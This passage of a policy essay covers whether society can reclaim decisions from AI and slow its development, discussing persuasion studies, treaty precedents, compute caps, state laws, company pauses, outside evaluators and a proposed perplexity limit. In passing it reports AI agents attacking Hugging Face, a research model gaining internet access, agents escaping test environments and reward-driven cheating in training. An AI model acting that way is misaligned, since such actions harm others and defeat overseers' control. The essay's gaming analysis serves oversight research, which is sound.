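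*Why do we need social singularity?* notes that both accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress. A halt would affect them differently. If progress stopped while firms still needed people for much of their work, the decline in dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues describe would stop too, but harms from existing AI could still accumulate.

### Whether people could take decisions back

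People delegated decisions long before AI existed. Shareholders let managers run companies but can dismiss them, so handing over a decision need not mean losing power. On this view, voters, courts and owners keep control of AI as long as they can withdraw what they have delegated. The end of Australia's Robodebt scheme supports this view, as does California's decision to bar Waymo from freeways.

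Ownership may protect people less than it seems to. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite their strong starting position. If AI systems made investment decisions that people could not follow, shareholders might keep their dividends but lose any real say. A firm that took decisions back from AI could also lose business to competitors that had not.

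The Minab strike shows that oversight can be hard even when people have the legal power to exercise it. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March what part AI had played, and in July lawmakers demanded that it release the findings of its investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not done so by 26 November. Officials withheld the findings, so the delay is evidence of weak control over the military, not of power passing to AI. AI could weaken that control further by giving officials something else to blame.

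Voters' power also depends on whether they form their own opinions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

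Covert persuasion probably had less effect partly because the subject came up only occasionally, while the open conversation was entirely about it. A one-point effect can still matter, since the gap between two parties would change by two points if one voter in a hundred switched sides. Even so, the result is evidence against the fear that everyday chatbots can quietly reshape what a population believes.

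Open persuasion by chatbots is powerful, though its effect depends on the subject. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. An earlier American trial, described by PsyPost, moved support for presidential candidates by nearly four points out of 100 in about six minutes. People who know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them can look for the other side's arguments, and rival parties can use chatbots too. These protections would be much weaker if one company or government controlled the systems that most people consulted.

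If people lost the ability to take decisions back, their attempts to do so would start to fail. A court might order an agency to stop using a program, and the agency might find that its staff could no longer do the work. A government might switch off a system and have to restore it within days because payments had stopped. Neither happened in Australia or on California's freeways. Organisations could test for this problem before a court order forces them to. The benefits office, for instance, could turn its program off for a day each year and count how many claims its staff can still assess correctly.

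## Whether society can slow or direct AI

Australia stopped using a faulty program to make benefit decisions, and California stopped Waymo from running its driverless cars on freeways. In both cases, officials were dealing with a finished product run by a single organisation. Slowing or redirecting AI as a whole would be much harder, because companies in rival countries are building it, and each can argue that the others would continue if it stopped.

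Some people conclude that competition makes AI development unstoppable. Amodei partly agrees. In November he called a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he thinks developers can and should slow down. Others, including the economics commentator Martin Wolf, reply that people have governed dangerous technologies before. Wolf (2026) argues in *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* that a "technological disarmament pact" between the United States and China would make everyone feel more secure.

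### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car. The commission thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads, a harm that people could see at the time and that tar dealt with.

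Current AI is becoming hard to change. Many companies use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American firms that have adopted Chinese models. Two committee chairmen in Congress called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. Developers also cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

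Superintelligence presents the other side of the dilemma. Nobody depends on it yet, so it would be easy to give up in that respect, but people disagree about whether it would do any harm.

Collingridge thought some control was possible. He advised decision-makers to look for mistakes early and to prefer technologies they could still correct. His advice is a reason not to publish the weights of the most capable models, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw or repair it for every user at once. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about a few companies controlling everything supports publishing them.

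### Ozone and nuclear weapons

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful precedent. It restricts CFCs, chemicals that manufacturers once put in refrigerators and spray cans. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, but governments did not agree to cut production until two years after British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and countries have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals the treaty covers.

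Only a few companies made CFCs. The largest, DuPont, provided about a quarter of the world's supply and could expect to sell the substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. Scientists can also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Researchers traced at least 40 percent of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again within a few years.

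Nuclear arms control has a more mixed record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are large enough for inspectors and satellites to find. States that gave up the bomb got access to civil nuclear technology in return, and many could rely on an ally's weapons. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000.

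But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the main nuclear treaty, North Korea left it, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. A commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI attributes the absence of a nuclear disaster to statecraft, luck and sometimes very narrow margins. A ban without inspections can work even less well. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them.

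| | CFCs | Nuclear weapons | The most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few chemical companies | A few states | A few laboratories, which depend on a few chip suppliers |
| Substitutes | Other coolants | Civil nuclear power, an ally's protection | Existing models and narrow tools, for some purposes |
| Verification | Air samples | Inspectors, satellites, seismometers | Large data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |

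Both agreements dealt with things that already existed. Companies had sold CFCs for decades, and the superpowers had built tens of thousands of warheads before they agreed to large cuts. A ban on superintelligence would have to work before anyone had built a superintelligent system, and its supporters could not point to past damage such as a ruined city or a hole in the ozone layer.

### Whether inspectors could find a forbidden project

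Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that such a ban is enforceable because the supply chain for advanced AI chips depends on a few companies. Miotti points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and that Nvidia produces most of the leading designs. The data centres use as much power as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates with freely available satellite images.

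Miotti adds that this will not last, because better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given ability requires. Ho and colleagues estimated the reduction at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations. If each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what a good chip of 2023 manages in training, the numbers are:

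| Years after the treaty | Operations for the same ability | Chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 |

A satellite can find a building that holds 29,000 chips, but 130 chips would fit in a large room. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) anticipates this problem and proposes that states lower the cap over time. A treaty could also restrict research on algorithms. Scher (2025) proposes such restrictions in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* but acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work.

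The problem may be close, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen below the limit in this example, going by what Kaplan disclosed. backslashN (2026), in the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, called this very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring large computers. Another user replied that "most" still allows for the strongest models to have exceeded the limit. Even so, a limit that looked strict in 2023 would miss many of the models a leading company now builds.

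### State laws and local votes

American states have passed the country's main laws on advanced AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

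These laws mainly make developers disclose what they do and follow their own plans. They let each company decide how capable a model to train. A $1 million fine is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company that New York's law covers, so publicity and lawsuits may deter companies more than the fine does. California's law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground.

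The federal government has mostly relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". It includes internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not legally binding, according to Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

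The US government can force a leading AI model off the market when it wants to. Miotti recounts that after Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic had to disable them. The interruption was temporary, and a later version of Fable is now on sale.

Voters have also used their power over local land use to oppose data centres. On 3 November 2026, local ballots in ten states included 41 measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) lists Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters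 in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026).

The votes are poor evidence that Americans want to stop superintelligence, but a town can refuse a building that AI companies need without fearing a takeover. The towns that refused also defied the president. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) had reported in September that Trump supported rapid construction despite local concerns. Companies can still build in other towns or abroad, so the votes won't slow AI much unless refusals spread widely. Refusals also block data centres regardless of whether they would train a dangerous model or help hospitals read scans.

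### Pauses and outside evaluators

An AI company can pause some training despite competition, as OpenAI did twice in two months. On 18 August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and testing its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that this training now runs without live internet access. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

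OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The company evidently withstood this, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra about six weeks later. But each pause lasted two weeks or less, and OpenAI decided when to start and stop. Gaining the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would be much harder.

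Companies can also withdraw their own safeguards. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, seven months before Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety cited the dropped commitments in calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". ControlAI's *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous. The company had just admitted that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities in one of them.

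Outsiders can now see more of what happens inside AI companies. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

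Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank supervisor has legal authority to order a bank to change course, while METR's staff can only report that a company broke its promises and rely on customers, employees or legislators to act. Their reports would still make promises to slow down easier to trust, since rivals currently have few ways to check whether a company is keeping them.

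### A shared limit on capability

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed an industry-wide limit on how far AI may exceed people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that this limit should change over time, and that laboratories should show they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

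Constantin notes that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, because even a temporary threshold could hold up a laboratory that failed to meet the conditions for crossing it. But the threshold would need a number to have that effect.

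Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, the text-prediction score that Pachocki had proposed as a shared measure the week before. For each piece of a test text, a raw model gives a probability p to the piece that actually comes next. Then:

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Perplexity reflects gains from better algorithms as well as from bigger computers, whereas a limit on computing power misses the gains from algorithms. For that reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considered perplexity a much better measure than computing power alone, but doubted that it was exactly the right one.

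Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on 4 December and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but he objected to basing a limit on perplexity. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures a model before that stage of training. A laboratory could keep the raw model just short of the limit and then spend heavily on reinforcement learning to make it a better programmer or hacker, without changing its official score.

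Kaplan's last objection is especially serious because OpenAI found that rewarding complex cheating during training contributed to the model behind most of the July attack. A limit on perplexity alone could shift money towards the stage of training where developers most need to be careful. A combined limit, with tests of the finished model and checks on how much research AI does by itself, would be harder to get around but also harder to agree on.

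Amodei wants to put several such measures into law. His November outline includes risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, slower development of frontier models and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A law would also help companies coordinate, since competition rules generally stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination need government support.

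Outsiders criticize this sudden agreement among the companies for different reasons. Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, distrusts it because decisions are seldom rational when everyone is talking about the same issue. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, supports limits but argues that voluntary ones reward whoever ignores them, as do rules that only one country follows.

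### A treaty and the rivalry with China

Miotti wants countries to ban superintelligence at home and use sanctions, export controls and intelligence sharing against anyone who tries to build it. MIRI's researchers propose something similar in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their agreement would stop dangerous advances while letting people keep today's safe applications.

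Whether China and the United States would keep such a promise depends partly on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. Imagine two rivals. Winning the race safely is worth 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, while a disaster costs each of them 9. If both race, each is equally likely to win. If both hold back, nothing changes. The average result for one side is then:

| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Both hold back | Only this side races | Only the rival races | Both race |
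|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.80 | −1.16 | −0.18 |
| 30% | 0 | −2.00 | −3.40 | −2.70 |

At a 2 percent risk of disaster, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. At 30 percent, a side does better by holding back if it trusts its rival to do the same, but by racing if its rival is racing anyway. With these values, the advantage of racing while the rival holds back disappears at 10 percent. If the loss from a disaster were 99 instead of 9, that advantage would disappear at 1 percent.

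*Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, assumes a danger well above that point and argues that no country that understood the threat would want to rush ahead. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, thinks the advantage from breaking a treaty could be enormous if the resulting AI turned out to be roughly aligned, and proposes penalties larger than the gains from cheating. Persuading governments of the danger would therefore help a treaty, but they would still need to check each other's compliance. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only when each side is confident that the other is constrained too, and that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide this confidence without trust.

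The example assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If hurrying makes both more careless, joining a race becomes less attractive.

The United States has some room to slow AI development. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. But the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, and a lead in chips matters less as algorithms improve.

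Presidents Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in May, according to *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), from an advocacy group that supports Trump. Amodei notes that the White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline is a much weaker measure than inspections, but it could prevent one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other.

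LeCun rejects a ban and compares it to banning jet engines in 1920. The first jet aircraft did not fly until 1939, so a lawmaker in 1920 could only have guessed at the dangers. Engineers later made jets safer partly by studying crashes. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, investigators traced the failures to metal fatigue, and manufacturers changed how they designed aircraft.

This is the Collingridge dilemma as seen by someone who would rather wait for evidence, and it is a strong objection to detailed rules for machines that nobody has designed. It is a weaker objection to banning the most extreme machines, because people could not learn from a permanent loss of control the way they learn from a plane crash. Lawmakers also know more about AI than their predecessors knew about jets in 1920, because they can study agents that have already escaped their test environments.

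### Reaching the development of AI

LeCun and Miotti disagree about the danger, but both assume that people can steer AI. LeCun relies on engineers to design safe systems and on standards to make sure they do, while Miotti relies on governments to forbid one kind of system by treaty. If competition made development unstoppable, the treaty would fail, and competitors would ignore LeCun's standards whenever they found them inconvenient.

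Society has steered finished products much more successfully than their development. A regulator can watch a driverless taxi, name the company responsible and withdraw its permit. Outsiders have much less to act on when the work happens inside a laboratory. California does require large developers to send summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and the new evaluators can look at some training. OpenAI's pauses did stop training, but no outside body ordered them.

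That difference will matter more if companies stop releasing their best models. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many staff no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop. Employees are also debating whether future models should be kept internal. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

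Customer complaints and regulatory recalls cannot restrain a model that has not been released, but such a model can still speed up AI research or escape from a test. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's central system can already cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but the company has not given any outside body the power to issue that order.
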